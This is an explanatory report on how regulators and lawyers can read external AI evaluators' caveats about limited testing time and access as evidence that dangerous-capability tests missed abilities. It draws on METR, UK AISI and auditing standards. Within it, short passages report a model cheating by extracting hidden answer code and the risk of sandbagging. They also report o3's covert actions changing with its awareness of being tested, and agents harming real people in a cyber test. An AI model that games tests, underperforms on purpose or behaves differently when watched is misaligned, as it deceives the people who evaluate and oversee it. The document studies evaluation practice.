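# Using external evaluators' statements about limited time and access as evidence of under-elicitation

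## What external evaluators do and why their tests can miss abilities

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, often let outside organisations test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In April 2025 one such organisation, the research nonprofit METR, published its results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It warned that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and that more effort could bring higher scores. TechCrunch soon reported the warning in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

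A warning of that kind is a caveat, a statement by the evaluator that the conditions of its test limit what the results show. A regulator who reads one has to decide whether the model can do more than anyone measured before release, and whether the developer broke a legal duty to find that out. The caveat bears directly on the model's ability but only indirectly on the developer's conduct. The reason lies in who runs these tests and how.

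### The evaluators

An external evaluator is any organisation outside the developer, private or governmental, that tests a model or reviews the developer's own risk assessment. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures how well models work by themselves on long tasks, mostly in software and AI research. It lists fifteen reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, and the developer took part in twelve of them. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own goals. SecureBio works on biological risks, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside tests of OpenAI's models.

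The best-known government evaluators are British and American. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science department, tests models for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It can also lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from the institute, which regained access after 17 days.

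The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The US and UK institutes once published long reports, such as the one on their joint test of a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the public may never see any caveats it now attaches to its tests.

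Early access depends on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had earlier or greater access.

### How a pre-release test runs

A test begins when the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator send prompts and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers. The evaluator gets a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training, and the public may later get a different one. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes at release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version,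 the model's raw written reasoning and a setup guide. OpenAI also gives some testers models with fewer safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

Next the evaluator connects the model to its tasks. A language model alone only produces text, so the evaluator builds a scaffold, software that lets the model run code, use tools, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes. (OpenAI calls this a "harness".) In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it takes a human. METR used the pattern of successes to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It was 2 hours 42 minutes. When METR ran the same model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold on a roughly comparable set of tasks, its preliminary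 estimate was below one hour.

After the first runs comes the slow part. The evaluator reads through the failed attempts and asks why each one failed. METR (2024) set out guidelines for this sorting:

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix and says little about ability. The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, a tool does not work, or the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
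- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A *tradeoff* is a failure that the evaluator could cure on one task at the risk of harm on others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

The evaluator then fixes the spurious failures and tries to help the model overcome the real ones through further training or a better scaffold. It does this on a practice set of tasks, because tuning the setup on the scored tasks would inflate the result. METR's guidelines call for repeating the cycle until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important causes. The evaluator runs the scored set only after that. If spurious failures appear there too, it fixes them and reruns those tasks, but it leaves the real failures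 in the results.

In the report that ends an evaluation, METR's guidelines require evaluators to explain each of the model's failures and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Evaluators who say they lacked time are often admitting that they cannot make that declaration. However, METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation, and they are not an industry standard.

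Deeper evaluations take longer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes light, automated tests that run within a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, with elicitation tailored by hand to the model, take one to two weeks to run. The deepest tests, in which domain experts probe the model at length, can take several weeks. The institute presented these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. By these estimates, METR's 15 days, which had to cover two models, were enough for a standard test but hardly enough for a deep one.

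### Why stopping early lowers the score

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks and fails 10. The evaluator reads the failed runs and finds that a broken tool caused 6 of the failures and the model's own mistakes caused the other 4. The testing window, the period in which the evaluator may use the model before its report is due, closes that evening. The evaluator has no time to fix the tool and rerun those 6 tasks, so it publishes a score of 10 out of 20, or 50%.

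Rerunning those 6 tasks could only have left the score unchanged or raised it, to 80% at most. The model succeeded on 10 of the 14 tasks that the broken tool did not affect, or about 71%. At the same rate, it would have passed about four of the other 6 and finished near 70%. But tasks that need the tool may be harder than the rest, which would make 70% too high, so the evaluator can only guess how far the original score was too low.

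The same effect occurred on a smaller scale when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and identified 7 tasks as problematic, for instance because they assumed tools that the agent did not have. Removing those tasks raised the time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged that this did not affect its conclusion about risk. It also warned that looking for faults only among failed runs is heavily biased, because faulty tasks that the model happened to pass stay in the count.

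The evaluator in the invented example had no time to finish elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Besides scaffolding, UK AISI lists better prompts, adjusted settings, further training and ways around the model's safeguards as elicitation methods. Under-elicitation is testing that measures less ability than reasonable further effort would have shown.

People will disagree about how much effort to elicit a model's abilities is "reasonable". METR's guidelines target the abilities that plausible amounts of further improvement would bring out. For claims about a model's strongest performance, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets the standard at the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. UK AISI considers what a well-motivated actor could achieve, and admits that it is a long way from being able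 to claim its tests reach that ceiling. A test can meet one of these standards but not another, so an allegation of under-elicitation means little until someone states the level of effort it assumes.

The gap matters most when an evaluator wants to say what a model cannot do. Success proves that a model has an ability, unless it cheated, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different scaffold or a larger budget. Before an evaluator can say with confidence that a model's ability does not exceed some level (an upper bound), it has to show that more effort would not have changed the result much. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. On a set of simulated cyberattacks run by UK AISI, however, OpenAI reports that raising the budget from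 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report a result like this as a lower-bound estimate.

An evaluator can report an unremarkable score without being able to rule out greater ability. In September 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had already tested, but said it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities.

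Limited time can also inflate a score. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. An evaluator without time to catch this cheating would have published a figure that was far too high. An evaluator's statement that it had little time therefore supports an inference of missed ability only if the unfinished work was elicitation, rather than checking successes.

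More testing time would not fix every underestimate, because a model may sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that outputs alone would not necessarily reveal sandbagging and that detecting it reliably will probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

### Whose test the caveat describes

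METR's warning about o3 concerns METR's own test. A legal duty to assess a model usually falls on the developer and concerns the developer's testing, which involves different people, tools and timetables. Anyone who uses an evaluator's caveat as evidence against a developer therefore has to show what it implies about the developer's own testing.

The o3 system card reports OpenAI's own evaluations and, separately, METR's. OpenAI ran its evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. An internal advisory group concluded from the results that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in any of the three categories the company tracks. METR saw only a subset of OpenAI's internal results. Readers can't tell from METR's caveat whether OpenAI did the elicitation that METR had no time for.

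There is some reason to expect a developer's elicitation to go further than an outsider's. METR's 2024 guidelines assume that AI companies have significantly better agents than the basic ones METR supplies. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. It asked outside experts to review that work rather than repeat it because, it said, few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure. This advantage also makes outside evaluators depend on the developer. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and said it had not verified this.

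Sometimes the evaluator, rather than the developer, limits the testing. In June 2025 METR reported on DeepSeek and Qwen models that it had evaluated without the companies' involvement. It had spent roughly one workday eliciting each model's abilities, and it cautioned that other scaffolds might bring out much more. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber tests in 2026 after AI agents in one of them took action against real people.

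## Reading the caveat and judging how much it says

To use a caveat as evidence that a test missed something, a regulator needs to know what limited the test and how much the evaluator claimed about the limit's effect on the results. Both are in the evaluator's own text, sometimes in a single word such as "might" or "likely", and journalists and developers tend to lose these details when they paraphrase it.

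### What limited the test

Most caveats trace back to one or more of six causes, which distort a result in different ways.

| Cause | Likely effect on the result | What would have cured it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Too low if the evaluator cut elicitation short; too high if it cut short the search for cheating | A longer testing window or more staff |
| Limited access | Too low, for instance when safeguards make the model refuse dangerous tasks | A version without safeguards, or permission to train the model further |
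| Weak tools | Too low | A better scaffold or a larger token budget |
| A different checkpoint | Unknown, since the released version may be stronger or weaker | The final version |
| Missing information | Score unchanged, but harder to interpret | The developer's internal results or details of training |
| Tests too easy | Score near the maximum, where it no longer tracks ability | Harder tests |

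The remedy for each limitation matters because it shows who could have acted. Only the developer can provide a final checkpoint, a version without safeguards or its own internal results, and the developer decides how long early access lasts. The evaluator chooses its own tasks, so a caveat about easy tasks gives little reason to criticise the developer.

One limit on a test can also cause another. In its warning about o3, METR mentioned both limited time and simple scaffolds. If METR used simple scaffolds because it had no time to build better ones, the underlying limit was time, but if it would have used them even with three months to spare, the limit was its tools. Evaluators seldom say in the caveat which was the case, so a lawyer who needs to know will have to ask them.

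In their joint government report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that the early version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted the prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, so the published scores already include those repairs. Their staff ran the full set of tests, found that some problems remained, returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. The remaining caveat is mainly about the checkpoint, since a version better optimised for tool use "might exhibit better performance on many evaluations". It is unclear how far the tested checkpoint differed from the public one, because the institutes elsewhere describe their subject as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024".

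A few caveats have none of these causes. METR distrusted its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated.

### How much the evaluator commits itself to

A general disclaimer is weak evidence of under-elicitation. In their December 2024 report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings "preliminary in nature" and their results "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". They added that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a system is safe or appropriate for release. These statements would be true of almost any test of any model. In these sentences the institutes did not say that they had missed an ability of o1, or that they had any particular reason to suspect they had.

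Wording like this is weak evidence because the evaluator would have printed it whether or not the tests missed something. Suppose that an evaluator has published 20 reports, and that later work revealed important missed abilities in 10 of the cases. If all 20 reports carried the same disclaimer, a new report with that disclaimer still has a 50% chance of having missed something. Now suppose that a particular warning appeared in 8 of the 10 reports that missed something and in only 2 of the others. A new report with that warning has an 80% chance of having missed something. No one is likely to have a record this clear for an AI evaluator, but anyone can compare a report with the same evaluator's earlier ones and discount the sentences that recur.

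A specific limit is a fact about one test. METR lists its report on Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, under April 4, 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from public documents, quotes this line from the report: "Most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week." The line shows roughly how long the work took, though "most" leaves room for work outside that week. It doesn't show who settled on a week, what METR left undone or whether another week would have changed the score. A lawyer who wants to argue from this line that the test missed an ability needs other evidence, perhaps from METR's record of unresolved failures or from the people who ran the test.

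In its April 16, 2025 warning about the limits of its testing of o3 and o4-mini, METR itself added that more effort could bring higher scores. This is an expert opinion, from people who had just worked with the models, that any error in the scores was probably an underestimate. METR was warning that the scores might be too low even though they were already surprisingly high. According to OpenAI, METR had found the two models more capable than other public models and ahead of its own projections.

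METR considered higher performance possible but did not predict it. In the warning, it did not say how much higher the scores might go, or that the difference would carry either model past a danger threshold. OpenAI also reports that METR did not take the results as a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. Anyone who quotes the warning to show that o3 was dangerous is therefore going beyond what METR argued.

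In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI also indicate the direction in which their results may be off, but they do so after the disclaimer, in their description of methods. They explained that because the testing period was limited, real-world users "will likely discover additional techniques that improve the performance", which is firmer than the "might" in their remark about tool use. They also spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to have a person do the same tasks, and for that reason thought their results "may understate" what the models could achieve. A reader who stopped at the disclaimer would have dismissed the whole report as boilerplate. Because sentences in the same report can differ greatly in strength, each has to be graded separately.

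An evaluator may go further and admit that it cannot set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR (2026) did this on June 9 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 generally beat an early checkpoint of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". (METR had reached a similar position on o1-preview in 2024.) After such a statement, the scores alone cannot show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

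That makes it the most serious admission for anyone who relies on the test as proof of safety. But it is weaker evidence of under-elicitation than the warning about o3. METR explained that it would need more ready-to-use hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. A better scaffold or better prompts could only have helped Mythos 5 solve more of the 38 tasks, which would have made an upper bound even harder to set. Nothing in the statement suggests that METR had failed to draw out the model's best answers.

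METR also assessed the risk, concluding that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It judged that its results, along with a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

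The scale rises from a general disclaimer to a specific limit, then to a limit with a stated direction, and finally to a missing upper bound. The top step is not always the best evidence. A lawyer should look for a missing upper bound to show that a test did not rule out a dangerous ability, and for a stated direction to show that more effort would have raised the score.

By contrast, METR placed the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. An evaluator that gives a range and draws a conclusion from it has judged the evidence good enough for that conclusion, even if it would have done more with more time.

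Some statements by evaluators look like caveats but are much stronger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a judgment of the developer's reasoning, whereas a caveat describes the conditions of METR's own test. It does not establish that the risk was high, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

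### Where the wording misleads

Readers are most likely to give too much weight to the word "preliminary." METR used it for its evaluations of o1-preview in 2024 and Mythos 5 in 2026, and the government institutes used it for their findings on o1. The o1 report also uses it for early versions of the tests, which staff ran on practice tasks before the scored run. Because evaluators use the word for such different work, it cannot show that any one test was unusually limited. A list of what a better test would have needed, like the one METR gave for Mythos 5, is far more informative.

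A reader may also make the opposite mistake and assume that the error bars already allow for the caveat. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, o1 solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts. US AISI and UK AISI calculated their error bars by dividing the standard deviation of a model's results across the tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For o1 that is about √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 0.08, so the bar runs from roughly 37% to 53%. This range reflects the chance involved in which tasks were chosen. The institutes stated that their error bars do not reflect how far the results might change with a different agent design, so a better scaffold could have raised the score above 53% without contradicting anything they published.

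A caveat may also apply to only part of a report. METR's phrase "with these tasks" limits its statement about Mythos 5 to the 38 software tasks, and METR drew on other evidence for its view of the risk. The institutes' remark that their results may understate ability begins with "Throughout this report", so it covers their cyber, biological and software tests. Their remark about trouble with tool calls matters most for tests in which the model worked as an agent. A lawyer who applies a caveat about one test to a conclusion based on another will lose the point once someone checks the report.

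Developers' summaries can leave out the caveats that suggest under-elicitation. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI includes what it labels as its own summary of METR's work. It reports that the work lasted 15 days, whereas METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives "only three weeks". OpenAI also notes that METR tested earlier checkpoints, but does not mention the simple scaffolds or METR's expectation that more effort could bring higher scores. Someone who read only the card would therefore learn that the testing was limited, but not that METR expected the limits could have lowered the scores. OpenAI mentions elicitation only in a general remark near the end, where it lists "accounting for known elicitation gaps" among the things that may be important for robust safety assurances. It did link to METR's full report, so readers don't have to depend on the summary.

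Dates and copies need the same care. OpenAI's web version of that card gives March 1, 2024 as its publication date, more than a year before the models came out, and OpenAI added a section to it on April 24, after their release. miclchen used an AI model to compile the list of testing periods, spot-checked and corrected it, and asks readers who need verified information to go to the original sources. A lawyer can use such a list to find a caveat, but needs the evaluator's own page, saved on a known date, for use in a case.

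### What auditors must do when they cannot check enough

Financial auditors faced the same difficulty long ago and have strict rules for it. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances. Sometimes the auditor cannot get enough evidence, which is called a limitation on the scope of the audit. The *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, sets out what the auditor must then write. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 3105*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

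Under ISA 705, the auditor first tries other ways of getting the evidence. If one of them works, there is no limitation to report. If none does, the auditor asks how bad the undetected errors could be:

- If they could be material (large enough to matter to readers of the accounts) but would stay confined, the auditor must give a qualified opinion. This states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter.
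- If they could be both material and pervasive, for instance because they might affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, the auditor must issue a disclaimer of opinion, which is a statement that the auditor expresses no opinion at all.

In both cases the auditor has to give the reasons for the missing evidence. ISA 705 groups these reasons into circumstances beyond the company's control, the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and limits imposed by management. Timing is the reason when, for example, the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the stock count. If management keeps the auditor out of the warehouse, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor reports this to the people who oversee the company and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law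 allows it, or otherwise disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB says more bluntly that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

Both standards reject "subject to" as too weak for a qualified opinion. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to make the exception for the possible effects on the accounts, not for "the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit". METR's line about a single week with Claude 3.7 would fail that test because it names only the limitation. In the auditors' form, it would say roughly that METR stands by these scores, except for any higher performance that it might have measured with more time for elicitation. The PCAOB also makes the auditor, not the client, responsible for describing the scope of the audit, so the auditor may not leave the explanation to a note in the client's accounts. Many people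 will learn about METR's test of o3 from a description written by OpenAI, which is the equivalent of a client's note.

A limited audit also has consequences for the company. According to the *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), written by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the staff treat a qualification about scope as a finding that the required audit has not taken place, and a disclaimer does not satisfy the rules either. The company's filing then counts as late, which can affect its right to use certain simplified filings, although the staff may waive an objection in rare cases.

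AI evaluators have no binding standard of this kind. They can publish a score without the closing declaration that METR's guidelines call for, choose their own wording, and omit who imposed a limit. A missing caveat is therefore hard to interpret. The evaluator may have faced limits and not reported them, whereas an auditor who signs a clean opinion has asserted that the evidence was sufficient. AI evaluation also lacks an agreed threshold, like "material" and "pervasive" in auditing, for when missing evidence should stop the evaluator from drawing a conclusion. miclchen records that Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, much as an auditor disclaims an opinion, but no standard required Apollo to do so.

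The auditors' rules are also a reason not to read too much into a caveat, because even these strict rules do not treat an incomplete check as proof of error. ISA 705 separates accounts that *are* misstated from accounts that *may be* misstated because the auditor could not check them, and a limitation on scope applies only to the second group. The PCAOB forbids an auditor to disclaim an opinion because of errors the audit found; those require a qualified or adverse opinion. METR's warning about o3 goes further than a typical limitation on scope, since METR offered a view on which way its result might be wrong.

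The comparison with auditing is imperfect because an AI evaluator often just measures what a model can do, which leaves it no claim to qualify or disclaim. An auditor checks claims the company has already made in its accounts against published accounting rules. The auditors' categories fit best when the developer has made a definite claim, such as that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and has asked the evaluator to check it.

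### A checklist for reading a caveat

1. Does the quotation come from the evaluator's own page, in a copy with a known date?
2. Which tests and which checkpoint does the sentence cover?
3. What limited the test, and who could have removed the limit?
4. Did the evaluator repair any of the problem before the scored run?
5. Does the same sentence appear in the evaluator's other reports?
6. Did the evaluator state which way the result is probably wrong, and did it write "might", "may" or "likely"?
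7. Did the evaluator set an upper bound, say that it could not, or leave the matter out?
8. What did the evaluator conclude about risk in spite of the caveat?

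## Reconstructing the time and access the evaluator had

"Limited time" can mean six days with one model or three weeks split between two models. To estimate what a test missed, an analyst needs the dates, staff numbers, token allowances and a list of what the evaluator could do with the model. Some of these facts are public, and the developer and the evaluator have the rest in their files.

### The dates that matter

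GPT-5 has an unusually complete public timeline. According to miclchen, METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. The preliminary results could therefore reflect only the first 22 days of METR's access, not the full four weeks before release.

The gap between results and release can be much longer. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation the same day, but its observations dated from September 23, 47 days earlier, and concerned a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Anyone who counted back from the release date would badly overestimate how long this test lasted. Between those dates, METR finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic,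 based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view. An investigator would still want to know how the model changed after the snapshot and whether Anthropic offered METR the final version.

A new checkpoint can also divide an evaluator's testing time. SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen. If the second arrived halfway through, SecureBio had about four days with it. Longer windows make such changes more likely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests something too different from the released version. A developer may therefore have had a good reason to shorten a window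 so that it could provide a later checkpoint.

A report's date is a poor guide to the time and access the evaluator had. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's Claude 3.7 report April 4, 2025, but Anthropic had released the model in February. The "single week" in which METR did most of that work could have fallen before or after the release.

### Documented windows, 2024 to 2026

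The weekday counts below include the first and last days and ignore public holidays. Figures sourced only to miclchen come from quotations of system cards and METR reports in that AI-compiled list, and still need checking against the originals.

| Model | Evaluator | Window | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | August 28 to September 9, 2024 | 9 | miclchen |
| o1-preview | METR | September 3 to 9, 2024 (six days) | 5 | miclchen |
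| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint, by February 2025 | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week, by April 2025 | About 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks, by April 2025 | 10 to 15 | OpenAI's system card; miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | July 10 to August 1, 2025 | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week, September 2025 | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
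| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 4 to 14, 2025, for preliminary findings | 9 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13, 2025 | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9, 2026 | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days, by September 1, 2026 | 10 | METR (2026); Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days, by September 22, 2026 | 10 | METR (2026) |

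All of these windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for most tests. METR's windows have not steadily shortened, since its shortest was in 2024. But the table covers only tests with disclosed lengths, which miclchen warns may not be representative. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol describes in some detail what OpenAI provided but doesn't give the test's duration.

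Some disclosures are too vague to establish how long an evaluator had access. Google reported that outside groups had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". OpenAI's red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. That period extends beyond the model's launch on May 13, and OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had access.

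Secondary sources are also inconsistent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues give "less than a week" in a footnote and "only 1 week" later in the same paper. miclchen quotes the footnote's sentence almost word for word but credits it to "Stein et al." The list also has firmer evidence, a quote from Anthropic's system card that UK AISI received an early snapshot on September 22, 2025, seven days before launch. If the institute needed even one day to write up its results, it had less than a week to test.

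Evaluators can gather very different amounts of evidence in the same amount of time. METR had ten business days with each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It ran five tasks on Opus 5.5 and three on Mythos 5.1, where it used the tasks only to complement its main evidence. That evidence came from Anthropic and consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. In a footnote that Anthropic reproduces, METR also mentions another source, which it could not disclose, that made it more confident about the upper bound of the model's capabilities. An objection that ten days was too short for Mythos 5.1 would therefore apply to only part of the basis for METR's conclusion.

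### Fifteen days or three weeks with o3

OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for the work on o3 and o4-mini are six days apart in calendar time.

OpenAI may have counted working days, which would reconcile the two figures exactly, because 15 working days make three weeks. But this is a guess, since neither OpenAI's sentence nor METR's mentions working days. OpenAI may instead have counted the days on which METR could use the models, and METR may have added the time it spent on analysis and writing. Both sentences describe how long the "work" lasted, without giving dates of access.

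METR's other reports don't make clear how it counts time. The "three weeks" it gives for GPT-5 fits the 22 days between the first checkpoint and the preliminary results. The "two weeks" it gives for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the 15 days between the first checkpoint on November 4 and the date of the report, November 19, but not the 10 days between the first checkpoint and the preliminary results on November 14.

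Until someone produces the access logs, METR's time with o3 can only be given as a range of 10 to 15 weekdays. A lawyer who argues that METR had too little time should assume 15, the figure least helpful to the argument. If the argument still works, the conflict between the sources doesn't affect it. The conflict matters more for estimating how much staff time went into the test, since 15 days is 50% more than 10.

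### What the evaluator could do with the model

Two evaluators with the same ten days can differ greatly in what they are able to try. Charnock and colleagues propose a vocabulary for these differences. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and they combine the first two into three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and sees outputs, and the developer shares little more than the model's system prompt, a list of its safeguards and brief assertions about internal tests. They suggest it for minor updates or models that pose low systemic risk.
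- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also train the model further on its own data, or see the probability the model gives each possible next token, and the developer describes how it ran its own tests. They suggest it for releases with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine and change the model's internal states while it runs, and can read full internal test reports. They suggest it for step-changes in capability, when the decision to release depends on the results.

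The paper suggests that these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice, but this is an interpretation of the Code.

Under this scheme, black-box access includes seeing the model's raw reasoning, using a version trained without safeguards and switching off the filters that block dangerous prompts. Everything METR could do with GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore still black-box, although it had far more access than an ordinary user. With Mythos 5.1, METR had black-box access but received more than minimal information. A single label would hide the difference between access and information, so an investigator should record them separately. METR also describes the reasoning it saw differently for each model, as "raw chain-of-thought" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "visible reasoning" for Mythos 5.1. Only the companies' records will show whether the reasoning from Mythos 5.1 was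 also complete and unedited.

Deeper access can make up for some lost time. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who can see token probabilities can estimate performance more directly, without relying on repeated sampling. Reading the model's reasoning helps to distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, and training the model further gives a more reliable upper bound on its ability. But evaluators still need time to build and debug tests. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build tailored scaffolds or rerun failed tests. They assume that the number of staff stays the same, so an evaluator that doubles its team for a short window may make up some of the lost time.

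For some questions, more days of black-box testing would not help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning as it worked. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment measured how the model tended to behave rather than what it was able to do, and Apollo has an interest in winning deeper access for evaluators. But an evaluator who can only send prompts could not run this experiment, even with more time.

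Apollo also asks that outside evaluators get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary. This parity is easier to check than "sufficient" access, since the developer's records show what its testers used.

Evaluators can also cite their own standard, AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed depends on the test. A test of hacking ability needs a version of the model that will not refuse to hack, and a test for deception may need access to the model's reasoning.

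AEF-1 is more cautious about time. According to the line miclchen quotes, it treats at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". A developer could reply that its model was only an update, or that "often" leaves room for exceptions. AEF-1 is not a law, but an investigator can use it to ask what access any given test needed and whether the evaluator got it.

### Rate limits, token budgets and staff

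In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time before release than they once had, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped its traffic, so they quickly hit the limit and could not finish large or thorough tests before release. Larger tests also used more computing power and cost more. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to the arrangement being voluntary.

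Axios doesn't name the testers who described shorter windows and gives no figures for any particular model, so its article can't show what happened in a given test. But it does show that the length of a window in days may overstate how much testing was possible, and that an investigator should ask who else was using the connection.

The effect of a cap is easy to calculate:

full runs possible = (days of testing × tokens allowed per day × evaluator's share) ÷ (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt)

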